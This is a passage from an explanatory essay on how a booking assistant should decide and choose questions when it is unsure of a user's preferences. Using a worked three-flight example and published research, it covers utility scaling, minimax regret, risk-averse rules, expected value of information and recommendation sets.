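A booking service with thousands of unrelated customers comes close to meeting these conditions, although an error in a shared prior would affect all of them at once. But long-run results mainly give the service, rather than each customer, a reason to follow the rule. When the probability that a traveller is thrifty is 0.9, the hurried traveller on flight A gets no benefit from the nine thrifty ones who are happy with it.

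The philosopher David Papineau (2008), asked about a dice game that can be played only once, holds that long-run results are irrelevant to whether a bet is rational. If so, the case for C has to rest on this single booking. Switching from C to A would give the user a 60 per cent chance of gaining 0.3 in utility and a 40 per cent chance of losing 0.7. The possible gain adds 0.18 to the expected utility and the possible loss subtracts 0.28, so switching would lower it by 0.1. This calculation doesn't involve other travellers, because the probabilities describe what the assistant knows about this user.

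Jackson's case differs in that Jill's patient knows no more about the drugs than she does, so he would presumably choose drug A as well. A thrifty traveller knows they are thrifty and would never pick C over A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the ex ante Pareto principle, which is roughly that we should prefer an option that gives every individual better prospects, given what is still uncertain. This principle would support C if every traveller knew as little about their own tastes as the assistant does, but travellers know more.

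The assistant's best defence to the thrifty traveller is that it could not tell them from a hurried one, who would have had a stronger complaint about A than they have about C. This is a fair reason to choose C over A, but it doesn't justify booking without asking. The traveller could have said in a few words which kind they were, and the assistant had itself calculated that knowing this was worth 0.3.

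### Patients who cannot answer

Some users can't be asked what they prefer. When an unconscious patient has left no instructions, relatives and doctors often try to choose what the patient would have chosen. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* proposes a database that predicts this from the treatment preferences of similar patients. The database might show, for example, that 90 per cent of people like the patient would want a breathing tube in that situation. These predictions would help the relatives decide or, more radically, replace the relatives.

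Critics object that predicting a patient's preferences from group statistics doesn't respect the patient as an individual, even if the prediction is accurate. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes the disagreement behind this objection. On one view, respecting the patient's autonomy only requires predicting their preferences correctly. On the other, it also matters how the prediction is made, and it should be based on information that the patient would consider properly related to their preferences.

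Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend predicting a patient's preferences with a language model trained on the patient's own data. They report that a prototype, which other researchers built with somewhat different methods, predicted preferences with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy. Its developers considered this at least as good as typical estimates for human surrogates. More personal data may make the prediction more accurate, but the result is still not the patient's own decision. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* points out that these tools produce probable reconstructions of what a patient would want, which differ in kind from preferences that the patient has considered and authorised others to act on.

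Earp and colleagues reply that when a patient can't answer and there is no clear record, nobody can know for sure what the patient would have wanted, so it makes sense to compare the available methods and use the best one. This seems right as far as it goes, since relatives also rely on uncertain beliefs about the patient.

Accuracy alone is not enough to choose the treatment, because some wrong predictions do more harm than others. Even if 90 per cent of similar patients want the breathing tube, the best decision under the belief is not to use it when those who don't want it would lose more than nine times as much from having it as the others would lose from going without.

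## Averaging over utility functions, and rules that avoid it

The expected utilities that led the assistant to book flight C depend on an assumption about scale. Each kind of user has a utility of 0 for their worst flight and 1 for their best. But multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences unchanged, so 0 for A, 10 for B and 7 for C describes the hurried user just as well. The averages, however, come out differently:

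| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty user (probability 0.6) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hurried user (probability 0.4), utilities × 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Expected utility | 0.6 | 4.0 | 3.22 |

The assistant now books B. If we multiply the hurried user's utilities by *k*, B scores 0.4*k* and C scores 0.42 + 0.28*k*, so B overtakes C when *k* passes 3.5. If *k* is below about 0.64, the assistant books A. Adding a constant to the hurried user's utilities doesn't change the booking, because it shifts every flight's average by the same amount.

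Boutilier (2003) examines this problem in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*. The title refers to averaging twice, once over the outcomes of a decision and once over the user's possible utility functions.

Changing the unit affects the booking in the same way as changing a probability. With *k* = 10, the assistant ranks the flights as it would on the original scale if it thought the user was thrifty with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 4), or about 0.13. At this value of *k*, it would book B until it was 81 per cent sure that the user was thrifty, and would book A only above 96 per cent. Nobody could tell from the bookings alone whether the assistant believes that hurried users are common or that they have a lot at stake. Answers from the user can correct a bad prior, but they don't change *k*. They only make it matter less, because once every remaining candidate utility function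 ranks the same flight first, no choice of units can change the booking.

Designers can choose a unit without noticing. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) represents preferences as weights and scales them in two ways, making either the weights or their squares add up to 1. For a single set of weights, the choice makes little difference. Each set in one form corresponds to exactly one in the other, and an error of ε in one becomes an error of ε√*d* in the other, where *d* is the number of weights.

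When the assistant averages over several possible users, its choice can depend on how each user's weights are scaled. Suppose the user is thrifty with probability 0.45 and otherwise cares equally about price and time. If the weights add up to 1, the balanced user has 0.5 on each. Flight A then has an average utility of 0.725 and C has 0.7, so the assistant books A. If the squares of the weights add up to 1 instead, the balanced user has about 0.71 on each. The averages are then 0.84 for A and 0.86 for C, so the assistant books C.

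Leaving the weights unscaled is also a choice about how much each utility function counts in the average. Two of Qiu and colleagues' simulated travellers might care only about price, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a smaller positive weight. They would rank every menu the same way, but the first would count for more.

### Putting users on one scale

Boutilier's condition for a meaningful average is "extremum equivalence", which requires all the candidate utility functions to agree on the best and worst outcomes and to give them the same utilities, say 1 and 0. A utility of 0.7 is then equivalent, for every candidate, to a gamble with a 0.7 chance of the best outcome and a 0.3 chance of the worst. We can treat the decision as a two-stage gamble. The first stage determines which utility function the user has, and the second is a standard gamble between the best and worst outcomes.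 An option's average utility is then the overall chance of getting the best outcome.

The three flights don't meet this condition, since A is the thrifty user's best flight and the hurried user's worst. We can try to meet it by adding outcomes on which everyone agrees. Suppose both kinds of user would most like a free direct flight and would least like a cancelled trip with no refund. Standard gambles between these two might give the following utilities:

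| | Flight A | Flight B | Flight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty user (0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Hurried user (0.4) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| Expected utility | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.756 |

The difference between A and B is twice as large for the hurried user as for the thrifty one, so *k* is 2 and the assistant books C. This is an improvement because *k* now comes from answers that users could give. But the method assumes that the difference between the free flight and the cancelled trip matters equally to everyone. A traveller who would barely mind the cancellation and one who would miss a parent's funeral because of it both get a range of 1.

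Health research relies on the same assumption. When Robinson and colleagues average their participants' utilities for life with seizures, they count the difference between ten healthy years and death as equal for everyone. Counting it as equal may be a fair way to treat people, but the gambles didn't measure how it compares between them.

Houlding and Coolen (2011), in *Adaptive utility and trial aversion*, examine the foundations of the theory in which people are unsure of their own tastes. That theory can put candidate utility functions on a common scale without requiring them to agree on the best and worst options. It treats an option together with the tastes of the person who gets it as a single outcome, so "flight B for me as a hurried traveller" is one outcome and "flight A for me as a thrifty traveller" is another. The best of these pairs gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Gambles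 between those two pairs fix the utilities of each candidate's best and worst flights, and the utilities of the other flights follow from the candidate's own preferences.

Nobody can play these gambles, because people can't choose their tastes. Still, someone who has never taken a night flight could make sense of them: "If I can't sleep on planes it will ruin my week, and if I can, I'll save a few hours." Who should answer for an assistant's user is less clear. The user already knows which kind of traveller they are and may have no view about being the other kind, so the designer would probably have to make the comparison.

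Money is a more practical unit. Suppose a hurried user would pay £500 to have B instead of A, and a thrifty user would pay £50 to have A instead of B. If C is still 70 per cent of the way up each user's range, the average values of A, B and C are £30, £200 and £161, so the assistant books B. These are the numbers from the first table multiplied by 50. This method assumes that a pound matters equally to everyone, which gives more influence to the rich and to people whose employers are paying. The assumption is more reasonable when the assistant knows its user's finances and is unsure only about their tastes, because the user's finances are then the same whichever tastes they have.

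Another method gives every candidate's utilities the same variance across the available options. In the original table, the thrifty and hurried users already have equal variances, so C stays best. Suppose we add flight D, a first-class fare with utility 0.9 for hurried users and −3 for thrifty ones. The standard deviation of the thrifty user's utilities rises to about 1.59, while the hurried user's is about 0.39. Equalizing them multiplies the hurried user's utilities by about 4 relative to the thrifty user's, and the assistant switches from C to B, although neither user's preferences among A, B and C have changed. Giving each user's worst flight 0 and best flight 1 has the same defect, because D widens the thrifty user's range of utilities from 1 to 4.

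Equal variance also assumes that every user has the same amount at stake in the menu as a whole. A user who hardly cares which flight they take gets the same spread of utilities as one whose job depends on the choice.

A system that learns utilities from choices can end up measuring them in yet another unit. In the logistic response model, only the ratio of utility to the temperature τ affects the answers, so large utilities are indistinguishable from infrequent mistakes. If the system assumes the same τ for everyone, it assigns larger utilities to people who answer consistently, which gives them more weight in the average. These people may have stronger preferences, or they may have read the questions more carefully.

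For routine purchases by one person, money seems the best of these units. It is a poor unit for medical decisions, where ability to pay shouldn't decide how much someone's suffering counts. For those decisions, fixed outcomes such as full health and death at least make the assumption of equal stakes easy to see.

### The same problem with moral theories

In the Happier Lives Institute's example, a person almost evenly divided between two moral theories could choose an option that was nearly the best under both. Calling that option the right compromise involves comparing the theories' scales, but neither theory includes a way to convert its units into the other's. If the worst wrong under one theory is a thousand times as serious as the worst wrong under the other, following the first theory may be better than compromising, even for someone who thinks the second is slightly more likely to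 be true.

The forum post *A fungibility theorem* considers someone torn between several aims, such as their own welfare, everyone's total welfare and the continued existence of human civilisation, each scored on its own numerical scale. By a general mathematical result, if the person can choose at random between policies, any policy that can't be improved for one aim without making it worse for another maximises some weighted sum of the scores.

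This shows that suitable weights exist but not what they are. Flight A maximises the weighted sum if the thrifty user's utilities get more than 70 per cent of the weight, B if they get less than 30 per cent, and C if they get something in between. Requiring the assistant not to waste anyone's utility therefore leaves it free to book any of the three.

Users are easier to compare than moral theories. They have similar bodies and minds, and their behaviour, such as how much sleep they would give up to arrive earlier, gives some evidence of how much is at stake for them. If a hurried traveller would miss an operation and a thrifty one would save the price of a sandwich, most people would agree that the hurried traveller has more to lose. It is less clear what could count as evidence that one moral theory's unit is larger than another's.

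An improbable candidate, whether a theory or a user, can also dominate the decision if its stakes are high. If *k* is 1,000, a 1 per cent chance that the user is hurried is enough for the assistant to book B. This is sensible if the stakes really are that high, but absurd if the 1,000 came from a designer's choice of units.

### Minimax regret

Averaging also requires a prior, which may be hard to justify. *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) avoids the prior by assuming only that the user's utility function belongs to a set *U* of possible functions. Each answer removes the functions that contradict it. For example, the answer to a standard gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the best result shows whether an outcome's utility is above or below 0.6.

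The *pairwise regret* of choosing *d* instead of *d′* is the most utility the user could lose by it:

R(*d*, *d′*) = maximum over *u* in *U* of [EU(*d′*, *u*) − EU(*d*, *u*)]

The *maximum regret* of *d* is its largest pairwise regret against any available option:

MR(*d*) = maximum over *d′* of R(*d*, *d′*)

The minimax-regret decision is the option with the smallest maximum regret. "Regret" here means the loss defined earlier, at its worst over *U*, not how the user feels afterwards.

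Suppose the assistant knows only that its user puts some weight *w* on price, between 0 and 1, and the rest on time. Flight A then has utility *w*, B has 1 − *w* and C has 0.7. These are the pairwise regrets:

| Flight booked | Regret against A | Regret against B | Regret against C | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

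The assistant books C. If the user first says that they prefer A to B, *w* must be at least 0.5. A's maximum regret is now 0.2, which occurs when *w* is 0.5 and the user would have preferred C. C's maximum regret is still 0.3, so the assistant switches to A. If the user adds that they prefer A to C, *w* is at least 0.7 and A's maximum regret falls to zero. The assistant can then stop asking, although it still doesn't know where *w* lies between 0.7 and 1.

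In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier explain how to compute minimax regret when outcomes depend on chance. Expected utility is linear in the utilities, and answers to standard gambles place linear constraints on them. Each pairwise regret can therefore be found by solving a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. There is one program for each ordered pair of options, so three flights need six.

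If each outcome's utility has separate upper and lower limits, the maximum regret of choosing *d* instead of *d′* is easy to compute. It occurs when each outcome has its highest possible utility if *d′* makes it more likely than *d* does, and its lowest if *d′* makes it less likely. In the earlier choice between a direct flight of eight hours and a connecting route that takes five or ten hours with equal probability, five hours has utility 1, ten hours has 0, and the user's answers have placed eight hours between 0.3 and 0.8. The connecting route has an expected utility of 0.5, so the maximum regret is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 for the direct flight and 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the connecting route. The minimax-regret choice is therefore the direct flight.

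Truthful answers never raise the minimax regret, because they only remove functions from *U*. A surprising answer can still raise a system's expected loss. On the original scale, the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3 if the probability that the user is thrifty falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

### An experiment with rental cars

Checking every pair is impossible when there are many options. Boutilier and colleagues tested their method on a car-rental problem with 26 features and about 62 billion possible combinations. They wrote the utility function as a sum of 36 parts, each depending on at most five features. The program picks the car with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of rivals, then searches all the feasible cars for the rival that gives this choice the most regret. It adds that rival to the list and repeats until the search finds no rival that gives greater regret. For one set of starting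 limits, this took 15 seconds and only 63 rivals.

Even for a single user, the parts of a utility function need a common scale. Otherwise a point of utility from the engine might not be worth the same as a point from the luggage space. Boutilier and colleagues suggest a few extra questions to calibrate the parts, and note that amounts the user would pay are already comparable. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas, 2012) develops the foundations for asking about utilities of this form and proposes several new types of question.

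To test the questioning, Boutilier and colleagues simulated users with random utility functions within the starting limits. The system asked whether parts of the utility function were above given values, concentrating on the parts that affected the current regret. At the start, the minimax regret was about 18 per cent of the best car's utility. Averaged over 45 trials, it fell to under 2 per cent after 80 questions and almost to zero within 160.

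Few people would answer 80 questions to rent a car, though Boutilier and colleagues consider even 160 reasonable when the stakes are high. A more serious limitation is that the simulated users never made mistakes. One wrong answer can permanently remove the user's true utility function from *U*, and the maximum regret is then no longer an upper bound on the user's loss. The system would not detect the error, because it never asks a question whose answer could contradict an earlier one. A Bayesian system with a realistic response model would still give the true function some probability and could recover.

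### Guarantees and their price

Boutilier and colleagues argue that limits on utilities are often easier to obtain than a good prior, and that a choice that is good on average is "cold comfort" to a user for whom it is far from the best. They mention procurement, where clients object to missing possible savings even when this is unlikely. Maximum regret gives such clients a guaranteed limit on their loss. It also limits the expected loss under any belief confined to *U*, so a system with a doubtful prior can use it as a check.

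The drawback is that the rule doesn't use probabilities. Suppose the assistant is 99 per cent sure that its user is thrifty but can't rule out that they are hurried. Minimax regret still selects C, with an expected loss of 0.3, even though A's expected loss is 0.01. Boutilier and colleagues answer that a few questions usually reduce the regret so much that this caution hardly matters. That is persuasive if the user is willing to answer questions, but not if the assistant has to book immediately.

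Another objection is that adding an option nobody books can change the choice. Suppose there is also a flight E, which is even cheaper than A but includes two nights in airports. Its utility is 1.8 for thrifty users and −1 for hurried ones. Adding E raises C's maximum regret to 1.1, because a thrifty user would have preferred E. A has a maximum regret of 1, and B and E both have more than 1.1, so the assistant switches from C to A. With the original probabilities and a fixed scale, maximising expected utility still selects C, which scores 0.7 to E's 0.68.

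Minimax regret doesn't escape the problem of scale either. If we multiply the hurried user's utilities by 10 again, the losses in the original two-user problem are:

| Flight booked | Loss to a thrifty user | Loss to a hurried user | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

The assistant switches from C to B, as it did when it maximised expected utility, but at a factor of 3.33 instead of 3.5. Finding the largest loss means comparing losses across candidates, which requires a common unit, as averaging does. Wang and Boutilier put all utilities between 0 and 1 and assume a known best and worst outcome, so their method treats the difference between those outcomes as equally important under every candidate.

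Some rules avoid the comparison. An assistant could reject only those flights that are worse than some other flight for every candidate, but this would rule out none of A, B and C. It could pick the flight most likely to be the user's favourite, but this doesn't account for how badly A suits a hurried user. C is attractive only because 0.3 is a small loss for either user and 1 is a large one, so a rule that can't compare losses between candidates can't take this into account.

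### Between the average and the worst case

A system can use its probabilities and still be more cautious than averaging would make it. One way is to find, for each option, the smallest loss that the system thinks has at most a 10 per cent chance of being exceeded, and pick the option for which this figure is lowest. A variant uses the average loss over the worst cases that together have a 10 per cent probability. Banks use similar measures for investments, called "value at risk" and "expected shortfall".

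On the original scale, the rules differ in how sure the assistant must be that its user is thrifty before it books A instead of C:

| Rule | Probability of "thrifty" at which A replaces C |
|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | 0.7 |
| Smallest loss at the 10 per cent level | 0.9 |
| Smallest average loss in the worst tenth | 0.97 |
| Minimax regret | 1 |

Suppose the assistant knows that 850 of 1,000 users are thrifty. If it maximises expected utility, it books A for everyone, which gives a total utility of 850 but leaves 150 people with their worst flight. Under the other three rules, it books C, so nobody loses more than 0.3, but the total falls to 700.

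When 950 users are thrifty, the 10 per cent rule also selects A. The 50 hurried users' share of the probability is below the cut-off, so the size of their loss doesn't affect the choice, and the rule would select A even if each of them lost 1,000. Averaging over the worst tenth includes the size of their loss and still selects C, which lowers total utility by 250.

These rules also depend on the units. With the original probability of 0.6 and the hurried user's utilities multiplied by 10, the 10 per cent rule selects B, for the same reason as minimax regret. If we apply the rule to utilities instead of losses, adding a constant to one user's utilities can also change its choice. Suppose we return to the original scale and add 5 to each of the hurried user's utilities. The lowest utility each flight could give is now 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.7 for C. Each of these has at least a 10 per cent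 chance, so the rule selects A, although it selected C before we added the 5. Adding a constant in this way never changes a loss, or the order in which expected utility ranks the flights, so a cautious designer should work with losses.

Extra caution needs a separate justification, because the user's own dislike of risk is already part of their utility function. One reason might be that a few large losses are harder to defend to the people who suffer them than many small ones. Another is distrust of the prior, but this is a weaker argument for rules based on the worst tenth, because those rules depend heavily on the system's estimates for unusual users. Chajewska and Koller, for example, had utilities from 51 women, so a type that makes up 5 per cent of patients would contribute only two or three of them and could be missing altogether.

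## How much a question is worth before it is asked

A cautious rule limits the harm from an assistant's uncertainty, but asking the user a question can reduce that uncertainty. On the original scale, learning the user's whole utility function before booking would be worth 0.3. A single answer usually reveals less, and it may be wrong. The assistant can still calculate a question's expected value before asking it, because its belief and response model give the probability of each answer, and it knows which flight it would book after each one.

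Suppose the system starts from a probability of 0.6 that the user is thrifty. It asks, "Which matters more to you on this trip, price or time?", and expects either kind of user to answer correctly 80 per cent of the time.

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability of "thrifty" afterwards | Flight booked | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Price" | 0.56 | 0.857 | A | 0.857 |
| "Time" | 0.44 | 0.273 | B | 0.727 |

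Weighting the last column by the probability of each answer gives 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.727 = 0.8. Without the question, the assistant would book C and expect 0.7, so the question is worth 0.1.

In general, if *P*ᵣ is the posterior after answer *r*, the *posterior expected utility* of a query *q* is

PEU(*q*, *P*) = Σ over answers *r* of *P*(*r*) × [highest EU(*d*, *P*ᵣ) over decisions *d*]

The *expected value of information* is the improvement on the best decision available now, *d\**:

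EVOI(*q*, *P*) = PEU(*q*, *P*) − EU(*d\**, *P*)

### Why it is never negative

The posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, average back to the prior. Here, 0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.6. Since expected utility is also an average over the belief, an assistant that asked the question and then booked *d\** whatever the answer would expect exactly what it expected before:

Σ *P*(*r*) × EU(*d\**, *P*ᵣ) = EU(*d\**, *P*)

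But the assistant doesn't have to book *d\**. After each answer it can pick the best decision under the new belief, which is at least as good as *d\**. PEU is therefore at least EU(*d\**, *P*), and EVOI is at least zero. EVOI equals zero when *d\** remains a best decision after every possible answer.

A graph of the assistant's highest expected utility against the probability that the user is thrifty shows the same thing. The curve is flat at a utility of 0.7 for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, and rises to 1 at both ends. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses the fact that such curves are always convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it. For the price-or-time question, the line joins the points at probabilities 0.273 and 0.857. At 0.6, the line is at 0.8, which is 0.1 above the curve.

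On average, a question reduces the system's expected loss by its EVOI. Let *M* be the average, over the belief, of the utility the user would get from their own best option. Before the question, the expected loss is *M* − EU(*d\**, *P*). Afterwards, it is the new value of *M* minus the highest expected utility under *P*ᵣ. The new values of *M* average to the old one, so the expected loss falls on average by PEU(*q*, *P*) − EU(*d\**, *P*), which is EVOI. In the example, *M* is always 1 and the expected loss falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

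The users' average loss falls by this much only if the model is right that 60 per cent of such users are thrifty and that 80 per cent of each kind answer correctly. The assistant's plan gives a utility of 1 to everyone who answers correctly and 0 to everyone else, so the average utility equals the true rate of correct answers. If the question is confusing and only 60 per cent answer correctly, asking lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.6, although the assistant expected it to raise the average by 0.1.

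### Users whom the question harms

Even when the model is right, some users would have been better off if the assistant hadn't asked. A thrifty traveller who misreads the question and says "time" gets flight B and loses 1, but would have lost only 0.3 with flight C. Compared with not being asked, 800 of 1,000 users answer correctly and gain 0.3 each, and 200 answer wrongly and lose 0.7 each. The net gain is 240 − 140 = 100, or 0.1 per user.

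Asking is easier to defend to each traveller than booking C without asking, because it gives them better prospects even judged by what they know about their own tastes. Thrifty travellers who know that they might slip when answering have an 80 per cent chance of getting A, so their expected utility is 0.8 if the assistant asks and 0.7 if it books C. The same is true for hurried travellers and B.

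A positive EVOI doesn't guarantee that a question benefits every user. Suppose only 70 per cent of users answer correctly and the assistant knows this. It then books A after "price" but C after "time", because "time" lowers the probability that the user is thrifty only to 0.39. Thrifty users now have an expected utility of 0.91, but hurried users have 0.49, less than the 0.7 they would get from C. The question is still worth 0.042 on average because thrifty users are more common. Hurried users would do better to refuse to answer, if the assistant inferred nothing from the refusal.

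### How the options change the value

If the travel site removed flight C, the price-or-time question would be worth 0.2 instead of 0.1, because without asking, the assistant would have to book A and expect a utility of only 0.6. But a compromise like C can also make a question more valuable. Suppose the assistant begins with a probability of 0.8 that the user is thrifty, and an answer of "time" lowers this to 0.5. If C is available, the assistant switches to it, and the question is worth 0.064. If C isn't available, no other flight is better than A, so the question is worth nothing.

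*Making Information More Valuable* (2022) studies this kind of change to a decision. It finds that a change makes all information more valuable only if the decision-maker's choices respond more to information and choosing correctly matters more. Adding C makes the assistant's choice harder to change at a belief of 0.6 and easier to change at 0.8, so there is no general answer to whether a longer menu justifies more questions.

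Using the same answer for a second, separate decision never lowers its value and can raise it. If the assistant must also book a return journey with the same three choices, and the total utility is the sum of the two journeys' utilities, the question is worth 0.2. A system that values each question only for the current booking will therefore ask too few questions of a regular customer whose tastes are stable.

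### Informative questions that change nothing

Many systems choose questions by *expected information gain* instead of EVOI. This depends on entropy, which measures how spread out a belief is:

H(*P*) = −Σ *P*(*u*) × log₂ *P*(*u*)

Entropy is 0 when the system is certain and 1 bit when two candidates are equally likely. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the user answers. For the price-or-time question, entropy falls from 0.971 bits to an average of 0.703 bits, so the expected gain is 0.268 bits.

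Now suppose the assistant knows that its user's weight on price is either 0.8 or 0.9, with equal probability. A question that reveals the correct weight gives one bit of information, nearly four times as much. But A is the best flight for both weights, so the answer can't improve the booking and the question's EVOI is zero. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* gives this as the main weakness of information gain, since often only a small part of the information about a user matters to the recommendation.

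One fix is to count only information about which option is best, so that the question about 0.8 or 0.9 correctly scores zero. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) proves that this isn't enough. The result is about programs that select which calculation to run next, but its example applies equally well to questions for a traveller.

Suppose the user is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and the wrong seat lowers their utility by 0.01. There is also a 10 per cent chance that they must arrive the night before, and a mistake about that lowers their utility by 1. The best booking gets both right. Asking about the seat gives 1 bit of information about the best booking and raises expected utility by 0.005. Asking about the arrival gives only 0.47 bits but raises expected utility by 0.1, twenty times as much. A system that chooses questions by information gain would ask about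 the seat, even though the ratio between the two gains in utility grows without limit as the seat matters less.

Information gain is often easier to compute than EVOI, and it can be used before anyone knows what the decision will be. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) traces the decision-based approach to Howard's work in 1966 and notes that EVOI doesn't directly cover open-ended interviews, where information may be worth having without a specific decision in view. For a booking, the decision is known, so there is little reason to prefer a measure that ignores it. In *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared EVOI with two entropy-based criteria in a simulation, and EVOI gave the best recommendations.

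*QUIVER* (2026) describes a program that uses both measures to search for designs that do well on several objectives. At each step, the program can ask the person a question, which it scores by information gain, or evaluate another design, which it scores by the gain in expected utility. The paper treats both scores as expected improvements in the decision. But a bit is worth 0.005 in the seat example and nothing in the example with two weights, so no fixed rate for converting bits to utility can be right for every question.

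### The best shortlist is also the best question

A system can show a user two flights to learn which one they prefer, or as a shortlist from which they pick one to book. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that if users always pick their favourite from the list, the best shortlist of a given size is also a best question asking users to choose among that many options. This is surprising because a good shortlist only has to contain something the user will like, whereas a good question has to separate one kind of user from another.

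The value of a set *S* as a shortlist is its *expected utility of selection*:

EUS(*S*) = Σ over options *x* in *S* of *P*(user picks *x*) × EU(*x*, *P*ₓ)

where *P*ₓ is the belief after the user picks *x*. When *S* serves as a question, the system can go on to recommend anything available and not just *x*, so PEU(*S*) is never less than EUS(*S*).

A shortlist of A and B is worth 1, since each kind of user finds their favourite on it. A shortlist of A and C is worth 0.88, and one of B and C is worth 0.82. When used as a question, each pair reveals which kind of user is answering, so each has a PEU of 1. A and B are therefore the best shortlist and tie for the best question, even though C is the best single flight.

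A list of the options with the highest expected utilities can be a poor shortlist. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with four laptops and two equally likely kinds of user, one who cares only about battery life and one who cares only about speed. The two middling laptops have the highest expected utilities, at 0.55 each, but as a pair they are worth only 0.6. The two extreme laptops have expected utilities of 0.525 each but are worth 1 as a pair.

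The proof starts with any question *S*. For each option the user might pick, find what the system would recommend next, and collect these recommendations in a new set T(*S*). Now offer T(*S*) as a shortlist. Users can take the item that the system would have recommended after their answer to *S*, or another item on the list if they like it better. They do at least as well as before, so

EUS(T(*S*)) ≥ PEU(*S*)

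Let *S\** be the best shortlist. For every question *S* of the same size, EUS(*S\**) is at least EUS(T(*S*)), which is at least PEU(*S*). Since PEU(*S\**) is at least EUS(*S\**), no such question has a higher PEU than *S\**. For example, if *S* is the question "A or C?", the system would recommend A after the answer "A" and B after the answer "C", so T(*S*) is the best shortlist, A and B.

The argument does not require *S* to be a list of real products. If users choose without error, a comparison between two imaginary flights, or any other question with two possible answers, is worth no more than a choice between the best two real flights. This is useful because people often find hypothetical choices artificial.

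The theorem also saves computing time, because evaluating a shortlist doesn't require the system to find the best recommendation after every answer. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, report that an exhaustive search for the best question among 187 items took 1,815 seconds, while a search for the best shortlist took 405. Starting with a set *S* and repeatedly replacing it with T(*S*) took 0.15 seconds. With 506 items, the times were two weeks, two days and 0.05 seconds. The fast method can stop at a set that isn't the best, though it usually finds a good one.

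### When users pick the wrong item

If there is a fixed chance of picking each inferior option, the theorem still holds, but the best set may be smaller than the maximum size, because every extra option is another chance to make a mistake. For the three flights, the values are:

| Correct choices | A and B as a shortlist | A and C as a shortlist | C alone | Expected utility after asking "A or B?" |
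|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.788 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.742 | 0.7 | 0.742 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.696 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In every row, the best shortlist is worth as much as the question. At 70 per cent, the best shortlist changes from A and B to A and C, which reduces the loss if a thrifty user makes a mistake. At 60 per cent, the assistant does best by offering C alone and asking nothing.

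Under the logistic response model, in which mistakes become rarer as the difference in utility grows, the best shortlist may not be the best question, but it is close. A user choosing between two options whose utilities differ by *z* picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*z*/τ)), so the expected loss from mistakes is

*z* / (1 + *e*^(*z*/τ))

With τ at one third, the expected loss is 0.047 for a choice between utilities of 1 and 0, where mistakes are serious but rare, and 0.005 for a choice between 1 and 0.99, where they are common but minor. The loss is larger for a choice between 0.66 and 0.33, at 0.089. It can never exceed about 0.279τ, or 0.093 here, and Viappiani and Boutilier show that the best shortlist of at most two items falls short of the best question by no more than this limit. The actual shortfall can be much smaller. In an example with τ at 1, the limit was 0.279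 and the shortfall was 0.015.

### Choosing questions without probabilities

A system that uses minimax regret has no probabilities for the answers, so it can't calculate EVOI. It can instead judge a question by its least helpful answer, which is the one that would leave the highest minimax regret. The best question is the one for which this remaining regret is lowest.

Suppose again that the assistant knows only that its user's weight on price is between 0 and 1. Flight C has the smallest maximum regret, 0.3. Asking "A or B?" guarantees an improvement, because either answer removes half of the range and lowers the minimax regret to 0.2. If the assistant asks "A or C?" instead, the answer "A" reduces the regret to zero, but "C" leaves it at 0.3, because the user's weight could still be 0, in which case they would prefer B.

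The theorem about shortlists holds here too. A shortlist's regret is the most that a user could lose by having to choose from it. The shortlist of A and B has a regret of 0.2, which occurs when the user cares equally about price and time and would have preferred C. No other pair has a lower regret or makes a better question.

The current-solution strategy, which takes less computation, asks the user to compare the option that the system would recommend now with the rival that gives it the most regret. With the three flights, the user would compare C with either A or B, and neither comparison is guaranteed to reduce the regret. The strategy does better in one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, which has five items and a minimax regret of 0.5. The best comparison there guarantees a regret of at most 0.07, and the one the strategy picks guarantees at most 0.1.

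### Why one question ahead is not always enough

EVOI assumes that the system decides immediately after the next answer. Suppose the assistant is 95 per cent sure that its user is thrifty. The answer "price" would raise this probability to 98.7 per cent, and "time" would lower it to 82.6 per cent. The assistant would book A either way, so the question has an EVOI of zero.

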